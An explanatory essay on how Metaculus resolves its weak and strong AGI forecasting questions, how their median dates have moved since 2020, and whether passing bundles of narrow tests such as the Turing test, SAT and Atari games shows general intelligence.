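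Neither man's claim qualifies under the developer-statement route. Huang didn't develop Astra, and he sells the chips it runs on. Brockman speaks for the developer, but he declined to make a formal declaration and didn't commit to a particular model. The route also requires a claim that the system can satisfy "these criteria", and neither man mentioned a Turing test, pronoun puzzles, the SAT, an Atari game or a model Ferrari.

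The best argument for accepting Brockman's claim is that a system smarter than people in general should pass all four tests in the weak question, since according to that question a typical college-educated person should find them easy. But the bundle requires a system to pass every test, and a system can be better than people at most things and still be bad at a few. Being smarter than people also doesn't make a system good at posing as one. The inference is weaker still for the strong question, which requires assembling a model car, because nothing in Brockman's remarks suggests that Astra can do that.

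The end of the contractual trigger also makes such remarks weaker evidence. When a declaration of AGI could affect its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI had a reason to choose its words carefully. Now the company risks very little by making the claim, and Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Business Today reports that Marcus has his own ten-point definition and thinks Astra meets only one or two of the points.

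Forecasters had a similar discussion in March 2023, after Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Jonathan Yan asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI, since sparks of AGI should already be more than "weak" implied. Erich Grunewald answered that people were really forecasting whether a specific set of resolution criteria would be met, not when weak AGI would arrive. The same answer applies to Astra. A one-sentence statement from OpenAI that Astra could pass the weak question's four tests would address those criteria, and the panel could vote if people disputed it.

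### Questions about the claim itself

Some forecasting questions ask whether somebody will claim to have AGI. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "no", as did another on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that traders on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year.

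These questions need no tests, but somebody still has to interpret the announcement. According to Constantin's headline, Brockman says AGI has arrived, while Siegler sums up Brockman's answer as "yes-ish". A strict administrator could reasonably rule that Brockman hasn't announced AGI, because he leaves the reader to decide whether it has arrived.

Careful wording helps here. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* requires the declaration to use the term "AGI" or its full form and to claim clearly that someone has achieved it. It lists qualifying phrases and excludes statements by private companies. If a question about companies had the same requirements, "AGI has arrived" would come much closer to passing than "I think we're there". A forecaster on such a question predicts what an official or executive will say,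 which depends on publicity and politics as well as the technology.

### What Metaculus did when a contest or test didn't happen

Metaculus has dealt with smaller versions of this problem before. In September 2021, two years after the last Loebner contest, it opened a question on when the contest would award a silver medal. It had scheduled the question to close in March 2025 but ended it after 33 days. The result was "ambiguous", most likely because the contest was no longer held. The weak question remained usable after the contest ended because it requires only a test of the same type.

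Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) asked about a test that might never take place, and its title included the condition "if such a test is conducted by April 2023". Metaculus annulled the question, presumably because nobody had held a suitable tasting. Forecasters had little reason to complain, since the condition was in the title.

A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution in December 2024. Forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of forecasts running from 40% to 75%. It is unclear how Metaculus eventually ruled.

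| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Community prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal | 5 | Median July 2031 | Ambiguous |
| Whether the 2018 Winograd contest would show significant progress | 72 | 33% | Ambiguous |
| Whether plant-based meat would pass a "Turing test" by April 2023 | 162 | 55% | Annulled |
| Whether a machine would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026 | 791 | 60% | Awaiting a ruling in December 2024 |

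Anthony's question about the 2018 Winograd contest and his follow-up for 2019/2020 both resolved as ambiguous. That makes four questions that depended on somebody staging a contest or a tasting and ended without an answer. This sample is far too small and selective to estimate how often the AGI questions will end the same way. The rate for all of Metaculus wouldn't be much use either, because most forecasting questions are about events such as elections, which happen whether or not anyone is forecasting them.

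The precedents suggest that Metaculus will close a question without an answer when the event it depends on has not happened. It has had less reason to do so with the AGI questions, because they have no near deadline and accept evidence other than a completed test.

### Waiting for someone to run the test

When a required test has not been run, Metaculus has so far waited. It could instead infer the result from other tests, commission the test itself, or annul the question.

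Waiting for the test is fair to forecasters who relied on the written criteria, and backdating the answer limits the damage from a long delay. But OpenAI may withdraw Astra before anyone tests it. The tester would then have to use a newer model, and the answer would become that model's release date, even if Astra could have passed.

A forecaster therefore has to predict whether anyone will test a capable system while it is still available. She may also wait decades for her score, which gives her little reason to update her forecast. Someone who thinks AI could soon pass the tests but nobody will run them should choose a late date, which readers could easily mistake for pessimism about AI.

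### Inferring the result from a harder test

An administrator could accept a pass on a harder test as proof that the system would pass the one in the bundle. This works best if the harder test contains the easier one. A machine that passed a two-hour test with expert judges would very probably pass a 25-minute Loebner round, but this isn't certain, because Barnett's replacement question has a more lenient pass mark than the Loebner medal. Passing an easier test doesn't show that a system would pass a harder one. A trader in the *AGI When?* discussion cited GPT-4.5's success in a five-minute test, but that result doesn't show how the model would do in the remaining 115 minutes of a two-hour test.

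The inference is harder when the tests measure different abilities. In the comments on *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, one reader argued that an AI able to automate all AI software research would soon lead to a system that could win the silver medal. The reply was that automating research might be even harder than winning the medal, except that the system wouldn't have to fake being human, for instance by hiding how much it knows. This exception is minor in the reply, but it matters more to an administrator, because a company can build a system that excels at research and still train it never to pose as a person.

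Small doubts also add up. Suppose an administrator is 95% sure of each of three inferred passes and has a real result for the fourth test. The chance that all three inferences are right could be as low as 85%. That may be enough for a newspaper article about AI, but it is low for a ruling that determines about 1,800 people's scores.

Under this policy, forecasters have to predict the administrators' standards as well as the technology. The a16z crypto article makes this point about betting markets, where prices can end up reflecting traders' beliefs about the ruling as well as the event. For example, suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that Astra can pass all four weak tests. She thinks the administrators would accept it without a full test with probability 30% if it really can pass, and 5% if it can't. Her probability that they accept it is

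0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5%.

Someone who saw only the 27.5% would conclude that she doubted Astra's abilities, when in fact she doubts that the administrators will accept it.

### Commissioning the test

Metaculus or a sponsor could also pay for the test. For the weak question this should be fairly cheap, perhaps a few thousand dollars at a rough guess. A final in the Loebner format needs four judges, four human participants and under two hours of conversation, and a computer can mark the two exams. Developers wouldn't need to take part, since Business Today reports that OpenAI is making Astra available through its API. For the strong question, paying for an attempt at the Ferrari model makes little sense until a robot can at least insert parts and drive screws by itself.

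Forecasters who knew that a test was coming could concentrate on what AI systems can do. But they would also need to know who was designing it, because the choice of judges and the instructions to the model could decide the result. The organisers should publish the rules in advance. They could also let anyone submit instructions for the model, so that it wouldn't fail just because the character it was told to play was badly written.

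Repeating the test on each new model creates a subtler problem. A failure leaves the question open, while a single pass could close it. Take a mediocre machine that fools each of four judges 30% of the time, and so has about a 35% chance of fooling at least two. If the organisers test five such machines, the chance that at least one gets lucky is

1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%.

Requiring the same machine to pass twice in a row would cut its chance of passing by luck from 35% to about 12%. Administrators already have grounds to require this under the weak question, because its criteria call for a system that passes "reliably".

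### Annulling the question

Annulment would spare forecasters a ruling based on guesswork, but it would also discard their scores for every prediction they have made on the question since 2020. The possibility of annulment also affects what they should predict. Because they are scored only if the question resolves, they do best by reporting what they believe about the cases in which it does.

Suppose Metaculus announced that it would annul the weak question if nobody had run the tests by the end of 2035. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the first capable system will appear before 2030 and a 40% chance that it will appear between 2030 and 2035. An early system leaves more time for testing, so she gives the tests a 75% chance of taking place in the first case and 25% in the second. The share of scored cases in which the system appears before 2030 is

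(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 82%.

She should therefore report 82%, although she believes 60%. The published forecast would make the forecasters look more optimistic about AI than they are. This is less of a problem in a question like the one about plant-based meat, where readers can see from the title that the forecast is conditional.

Commissioning the tests looks like the best choice for the weak question, because they are cheap and a pass could still be dated to the model's public release. Waiting makes more sense for the strong question, since no robot is close to building the car. Inference would be useful for small gaps, such as whether a model that can do the SAT from text can also read the pages. It is a poor substitute for the conversation test, because developers may have deliberately trained the required behaviour out of their models.

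### Questions that start "after AGI"

Other forecasts depend on Metaculus deciding which system was the first AGI, or when it arrived. In October 2026, Metaculus listed questions about the world "five years after AGI", including what share of Americans would have a job (the median was 39.7%), how fast the world economy would be growing (7.41% a year) and whether humans would be extinct (1%). Others were about who would develop AGI first, and whether that group would belong to a for-profit company (87%) or a government project (11%).

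Any dispute about one of the two bundles also affects questions that take their starting date from it. Backdating can also put the date being forecast in the past. If Metaculus decided in 2035 that a system from 2029 had met the strong question's criteria, a question about employment "five years after AGI" would refer to 2034. The figures for that year would already be public, so forecasters could look up the answer instead of predicting it.

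The starting date matters even more when the question asks about an interval. Metaculus's forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI, with the middle half of the forecast running from 8 months to nearly 10 years. Their median date for weak AGI was September 2027, and 28 months after that is January 2030. If Metaculus ruled that Astra had qualified in September 2026, and superintelligence still arrived in January 2030, the interval would be 40 months, a year longer with no change in the pace of AI.

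Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) has this problem twice, because somebody must decide both when a machine passed the silver test and when an AGI system appeared. Its 41 forecasters put the gap at about 1.3 years. Two rulings, each off by a few months, could easily change the gap by half. If either event never received a date, Metaculus would probably have to close the question without an answer.

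Conditional questions can also be annulled. Metaculus annulled one about the date of AGI, with a median forecast of 16 May 2030, presumably because its condition was never met. Forecasters on such questions accept the risk that their work will go unscored for reasons unrelated to the quality of their judgment.

Metaculus's decision on the strong question also affects markets on other sites. Manifold's market on whether the strong question is too weak can't resolve until Metaculus resolves that question. The market's creator will then decide whether the system that qualified deserves to be called AGI. If Metaculus had relied on a developer's statement, he would have to judge a system that nobody had put through the tests. Another Manifold market copies the strong question and is supposed to resolve "according to the same criteria", which doesn't necessarily mean following Metaculus's decision.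 Two administrators reading the same text could disagree about whether a demonstration was "sufficiently similar" and so date the first general AI system differently.

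## How the forecast dates moved and how they have been read

Metaculus's median dates for both AGI questions are decades earlier than they were in 2020, but nearly all of that change had happened by March 2023. Since then the medians have moved back and forth by a few years without a clear trend.

### The fall of 2022

The weak question's early dates were erratic. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the median at 2050 in early 2020. According to a comment on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), it had fallen to 2032 by August 2020 and risen to 2047 by October 2021. By 12 April 2022 it had dropped six years to 2036, and a week later it was at 2032.

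Leong thought recent research papers had caused the drop. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), suggested three announcements as the cause: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large language model; and Chinchilla, a study of how model size, data and computing power should grow together. Greg Colbourn, who commented on Leong's post, wondered whether the date had first moved later because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, and then earlier because people saw PaLM as its equivalent.

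Alexander also suspected a social cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had just published a despairing post on the forum LessWrong, and many readers were panicking even though it contained little new information about timelines. Alexander did not know whether such panic could move a forecast.

New forecasters probably contributed to the earlier median. The question had 284 forecasters in March and 354 in mid-April. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers had arrived with earlier dates. If the 70 newest forecasts all came from newcomers, the weighting formula that Metaculus now uses would give them about 87% of the total weight. The median could then have moved years earlier without anyone changing their mind.

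The log in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* shows the median moving from November 2032 to 14 June 2032 in under three hours on the afternoon of 19 April. A handful of new forecasts is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in the outlook for AI.

The date kept moving earlier for the rest of the year, and by March 2023 it was a little over two years away. The strong question's median also moved much earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 2020 median about 50 years away. In April 2022 it was 2045, according to a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), and by March 2023 it was about 2033.

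### The dates from 2020 to 2026

Some stored copies of Metaculus's pages are labelled with dates that are later than their contents. Two copies labelled autumn 2025 show 1,516 forecasters on the weak question and 1,421 on the strong one, but the questions already had 1,663 and 1,741 that summer, so the copies probably date from 2024 or earlier. A copy that shows 568 comments on the weak question must come from soon after 30 October 2025, when there were 565. One copy of the strong question is labelled February 2025 and gives a forecast of mid-2030. That label looks right, because Longterm Wiki's summary of Ånestrand's survey from that month gives the same forecast.

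| Date | Weak question: median (middle half) | Strong question: median (middle half) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 (2026–2044) | 2045 (2032–2067) | Gaensbauer |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
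| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| 2024 or earlier | – | November 2031 (June 2027 – April 2042) | Metaculus |
| Probably 2024 | November 2027 (December 2025 – June 2032) | – | Metaculus |
| Probably 2024 | October 2027 (December 2025 – March 2032) | July 2032 | Metaculus |
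| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| Probably early 2025 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
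| About November 2025 | November 2027 | August 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |

The middle half of the forecast distribution for the strong question has narrowed from 35 years in April 2022 to about eight and a half. Individual forecasters have become more certain, or they agree with each other more, or both.

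### Edits, rulings and news about AI

The median forecast date can move because forecasters learn something about AI, because somebody edits the question, or because forecasters change their minds about how Metaculus will resolve it.

The edits explain little of the movement since 2023. The two known changes to the tests made the questions easier, which should have moved the medians earlier if it had any effect, but the medians moved later. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the weak question lost its limit on SAT exams and its median moved later by more than two years. The strong question's median moved later by three years between February 2025 and February 2026, around the time the question lost its minimum for subject scores.

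Doubts about whether anyone would run the tests may partly explain why the forecast dates moved later. From July 2025 to July 2026, the weak question's median stayed between 1.6 and 2.1 years away, so the forecast date moved back about as fast as time passed. If forecasters thought the models were steadily getting closer to passing the four tests, the expected wait should have shrunk. But if the models are nearly good enough and the main obstacle is that nobody stages a proper Turing test, the wait can stay the same however much the models improve. Slower progress than forecasters had expected would produce the same pattern, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

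The reasons forecasters give on the site don't settle it either. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them. On the weak question in October 2025, the factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. On the strong question in March 2026, the top two were war over Taiwan, with 84 votes, and strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52. These are mostly guesses (or jokes) about what might move the date in future.

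Between July and October 2026, the weak median moved earlier by almost a year and the strong median by almost two. None of the known edits falls in that period. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, but the timing alone doesn't show that forecasters were reacting to it. News about AI would move both medians at once, but so could a belief that Metaculus had become more lenient, since the same administrators rule on both questions.

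### A lower quartile in the past

On 26 October 2026 the weak question's lower quartile, 23 September, was already more than a month in the past. Forecasts from 2020 carry too little weight to explain this. Forecasts made in the summer of 2026, when September was still in the future, might explain part of it. The rest presumably comes from forecasters who expect Metaculus to decide that an existing system qualifies and to backdate its answer.

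If so, the published median of 3 September 2027 isn't an estimate of when a new system will qualify. Assuming the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 27% of it lies before 26 October 2026. Someone who is sure that nothing has qualified yet would exclude that 27%, and the median of what remains is about November 2028.

In July the median was August 2028. Its move to an earlier date since then might therefore reflect little more than a growing belief that an existing system will be judged to qualify. That belief can't explain why the strong question's median also moved earlier, because that question's lower quartile is still in the future.

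Backdating also means that a missed date doesn't prove a forecast wrong. The Decoder's article, probably from spring 2023, reported a median of January 2026 for the weak question. That month passed without a resolution, but Metaculus could still rule that a system from 2025 had qualified.

### How the dates became forecasts of "AGI"

The Decoder's headline turned the weak question's date into "human-like AI by 2026". The article describes the criteria, but it says that weak AGI should be able to perform all the tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The question requires only four tasks that such a person should find easy, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do many others.

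*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* went further and treated the weak question's date as the date of the apocalypse. This was partly a joke, since its author wasn't worried about rogue AI, but he kept recording how far away "the apocalypse" was as the median changed.

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the Metaculus forecast for "Strong AGI" as about November 2033, in a table that defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people "across virtually all tasks". A reader would naturally apply that definition to the date, but the forecast is for a system that can pass two exams, hold a long conversation and assemble a model car. *Timelines to AGI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to AI development, keeps the word "weak" but lists the Metaculus date beside forecasts by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as though all three forecasts were for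 the same event.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* discusses at length how nobody agrees on what AGI means, but it doesn't give the definition behind its own 2033 figure. It also says the forecast dates are moving earlier at an accelerating rate, although by early 2026, when its figures were current, the strong question's median had been moving later for a year. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reported the same 2033 median in February 2026, but mentioned the move to later dates and warned that the question's definition "is not great".

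Readers who go by the question titles can also find apparent contradictions. One, in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, couldn't see why the forecast date for strong AGI was 11 years after the date for weak AGI when forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that this was an inconsistency Metaculus users had pointed out before but never fixed.

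The gap between the two questions' forecast dates has since shrunk to about three years, but the forecasts still oddly imply that superintelligence will arrive ten months before the first "general AI system". This result comes from adding the forecast interval between weak AGI and superintelligence to the forecast date for weak AGI.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. Medians don't add up in this way. If two independent waits each follow an exponential distribution with a median of one year, the median of their total is about 2.4 years. Only 357 people had forecast the interval, compared with about 1,900 for the strong question. A superintelligent program could also exist for some time before anyone had it build a model Ferrari.

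### Complaints from forecasters, and a defence

Some forecasters warned early on about the resolution criteria. Ryan Carey replied to Leong in 2022 that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. The question was still open more than four years later, but that doesn't show that AI has stood still. A reply to *AI risk timelines 10 chance by year X should be the headline* objected that the post had based alarming conclusions on questions that use poor indicators of AGI. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, David Mathers complained that the tests matter little in themselves and that people presume they accompany changes that matter more, such as the automation of labour.

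Leong had partly answered this in a footnote to his 2022 post. He conceded that the criteria might not be what people usually mean by AGI, but he thought that a forecasting contest needed objective criteria and that a system that met them would surely have immense implications.

Others doubted the forecasts regardless of how AGI was defined. Guy Raveh thought they were no more reliable than chance. Vasco Grilo responded with Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus community's forecasts a year before resolution averaged 0.145 on 334 questions of all kinds, but 0.254 on 13 questions about AI, slightly worse than always answering 50%. However, 13 questions is a very small sample, and giving a probability for a yes-or-no event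 differs from forecasting a date decades away. Grilo still thought it wasn't obvious that people should ignore the AI forecasts, and noted that Epoch had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when combining several groups' judgments about AI timelines.

Gabriel Mukobi offered a more modest defence in the same discussion, arguing that people shouldn't defer to the dates but that it is useful to see how the community's predictions have changed over time. If, for example, the criteria make the published date three years later than the one forecasters would give for AGI as they understand it, and that gap is the same in January and June, then subtracting one date from the other removes the error and still shows how opinion changed.

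This works only if the error stays the same. It probably did over a few months without edits, such as July to October 2026 on the strong question, unless forecasters' expectations about the administrators changed. It is much less likely to have done so from 2020 to 2026, while Metaculus rewrote the tests, newcomers outnumbered the original forecasters several times over, and people began to doubt that anyone would ever run a proper Turing test.

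## Whether passing a set of narrow tests shows general intelligence

David Mathers's complaint that the weak question's tests matter little in themselves raises a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the formal study of construct validity began in psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. General intelligence is hard to measure because it can't be observed directly either.

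AI researchers have often neglected to show that a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

### The argument for a bundle

A specialised program can pass almost any single test in a bundle, as Unicorn did with the pronoun puzzles. The argument for bundling is that such a program would fail a second, quite different test, so general ability is the best explanation when one system passes several unlike tests. One forum user defended the weak question by arguing that a single system able to pass all four tests would be general enough to do many other things.

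Passing several narrow tests could be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing one. Suppose a general system passes every test, while a program without general ability has a 10% chance of passing each one. The general system is then 10 times as likely to pass any one test. If the results are independent, it is 10,000 times as likely to pass all of a set of four.

But suppose a program that passes the first test has a 90% chance of passing each of the others. Its chance of passing all four is

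0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3%,

so a full pass is only about 14 times as likely from the general system, and the last three tests have added very little. The argument therefore depends on whether the tests are really different from one another, as well as on whether AI models have anything like a general ability.

### One factor behind most of the variation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. The largest factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's test scores, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*.

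Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor like the one found in human test scores. They compared 591 language models on 12 tests, including WinoGrande and several groups of questions from MMLU. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) report larger shares.

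| Study | Sample | Tests | Variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations (some are the same model at different effort settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Typical studies of people | – | – | 40–50% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable because the last two AI studies used principal component analysis instead of the closely related factor analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis allows for errors specific to each test, whereas principal component analysis mixes them into its estimates of ability.

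The number of tests matters too. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first principal component accounts for

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variation. With *r* at 0.5, that is 54% for twelve tests and 60% for five. Even five completely unrelated tests would give 20%. Krakauer's 90% is therefore slightly flattered by the short list, though the underlying correlations are still very high.

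The common factor also extends to the four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks that resemble paid work, which did not form a separate factor. The average of a system's other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation in its score on a work-like benchmark. This supports the use of bundles because it suggests that exam results carry information about more useful tasks. However, the eleven scores included the other work-like benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks measured performance in an actual job.

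A single score doesn't completely describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Poor vision would matter for the Atari game and the model car, even if the model had excellent exam results.

The larger limitation is that these studies mostly cover exam-like tests. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, so they refused to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They also had no tests involving video games, robots or judges trying to detect a machine. The common factor is decent evidence that a model with a high MMLU score will also do well at pronoun puzzles, but it is very little evidence about whether the model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari.

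### Why correlation among models means less than among people

Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Scores on different tests can correlate across language models for a similar reason. Krakauer points out that the models aren't independent draws from a population, since developers design each one to improve on the last. Later models therefore tend to do better than early ones on all the tests. The models also train on much of the same text, and developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks.

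Krakauer's figures show how much difference release dates could make. The date alone accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the two tests had nothing else in common, their correlation would still be

√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58,

which is higher than the average correlation between mental tests in people.

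Release dates don't fully explain the general factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, one component still accounted for 77% of the variation, and every pair of tests remained positively correlated. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the largest factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no drop at all. Zhu also notes that removing the trend removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

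The remaining correlation could still reflect how much a developer spent. If two companies release models in the same month and one has used far more computing power and data, its model will probably be better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. More training may well produce general ability, but the correlation would look much the same if training produced many separate skills at once.

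Psychologists have argued for a century about whether doing well on a set of narrow tests shows general intelligence in people. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which almost everyone accepts, from *g* as a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. On some theories there is no such capacity, and scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Factor analysis can't determine whether such a capacity exists, in people or in models.

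A strong common factor also doesn't show that any model is capable, because the factor only describes how models differ from one another. A group of weak models could have a very strong common factor if the better ones were better at everything. Ilić and Gignac make a related point about people, in whom general intelligence appears at every level of ability. So even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that 600 points on the SAT or 90% on MMLU is the right threshold.

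The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024, as developers began to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so this finding is tentative. If the trend is real, passing one test will predict success on the others less well, which will strengthen the case for requiring several.

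### Whether the tests are different enough

A strong common factor supports the idea that models have a general ability, but it also implies that a second exam in a bundle adds little to the first, as in the 14-to-1 case above. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a defect of current benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

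*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by what the benchmarks' designers meant them to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should have if reasoning and knowledge are different abilities. Assuming separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning also hardly improved predictions of which individual questions each model would get right.

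Whether benchmarks ranked models alike depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Benchmarks graded by another language model tended to produce similar rankings, whatever their subject. One set of questions about social bias also had more in common with reasoning tests than its subject suggests. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

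This study means that different names and subjects are weak evidence that two tests measure different things. Passing both the SAT and the pronoun puzzles, or both MMLU and APPS, may well be weaker evidence of general intelligence than passing two independent tests. The study doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. Desai and colleagues concede that they didn't separate out the general factor, which could produce high correlations between almost any two capability tests.

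The other components are more promising as evidence of general intelligence, because holding a conversation with a hostile judge, timing a jump in an Atari game and fitting a 3 mm screw have little in common with an exam or with one another. Most of each bundle's breadth therefore comes from the tests that are hardest to set up, rather than from the exams that developers run routinely.

### Skill that developers can buy

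François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence. In Krakauer's summary, enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, a better sign of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something new.

IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to Ilić and Gignac, the psychologist Douglas Detterman responded that Watson would probably do poorly on reasoning tasks, because IBM had built it to answer quiz questions. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for computers, with two levels of difficulty. At the first level, developers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the machine would have to rely on its existing programming,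 and only a machine that passed at this level would count as intelligent.

Detterman also proposed a bundle of tests, so his objection was to preparing for the tests rather than to combining them. Metaculus's bundles are closer to his first level, because the tests are public and developers have years to prepare. The weak question's old limit on SAT exams moved it towards the second level, but that limit no longer applies.

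A forum critic of the weak question similarly argued that its components, apart from the Turing test, are narrow tasks that involve little or no new learning. The Atari test limits practice to less than 100 hours of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the critic pointed out that a developer could first train the model on very similar games.

The question's defender replied that nobody seems to be training a system just to pass these tests, even though it might already be possible. If a model sold for general office work passed all four tests, special preparation would indeed be an unlikely explanation. But a prize or publicity could give a developer a reason to train a narrow system for the tests. If that system had even a 50% chance of passing all four, a general system would be at most twice as likely to pass.

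Ilić and Gignac think modern language models may partly meet Detterman's stricter standard, since developers know not to train models on the tests used to evaluate them. But Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents general intelligence or "artificial general achievement", meaning broad skill acquired through training.

### Four tests out of a great many tasks

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues also argued in 2021 that benchmark designers often don't specify clearly what they are trying to measure, a criticism that Desai and colleagues take up. The problem is especially serious for general ability, which has no obvious limits on what it includes. A driving test can cover most of what drivers do, but no list of four or even forty tests covers everything that a generally intelligent system should be able to do or learn.

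A small sample can support conclusions about a large population, but four tests is a very small sample. If the tests were selected at random from all the tasks that matter, a system that could do only 47% of those tasks would still pass all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 5% significance threshold, four passes would rule out only systems that fail more than about half of the tasks. Ruling out systems that fail more than 10% would take 29 passes in a row.

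The real tests aren't a random selection, either. Their authors chose them partly because they were easy to specify and score, and then published the list. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that tasks the examiner doesn't reveal in advance measure generality better than a fixed set does. It proposes a test in which judges can design any experience they like for the system.

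The conversation tests in the two bundles already give judges some freedom to choose the tasks. A judge can ask about chess openings, then family arguments, then a mistake the machine made ten minutes earlier, so a long conversation provides far more evidence than one randomly chosen task. This makes passing the Turing test the best evidence of generality in either bundle, even though the test unfairly requires the machine to pretend to be human.

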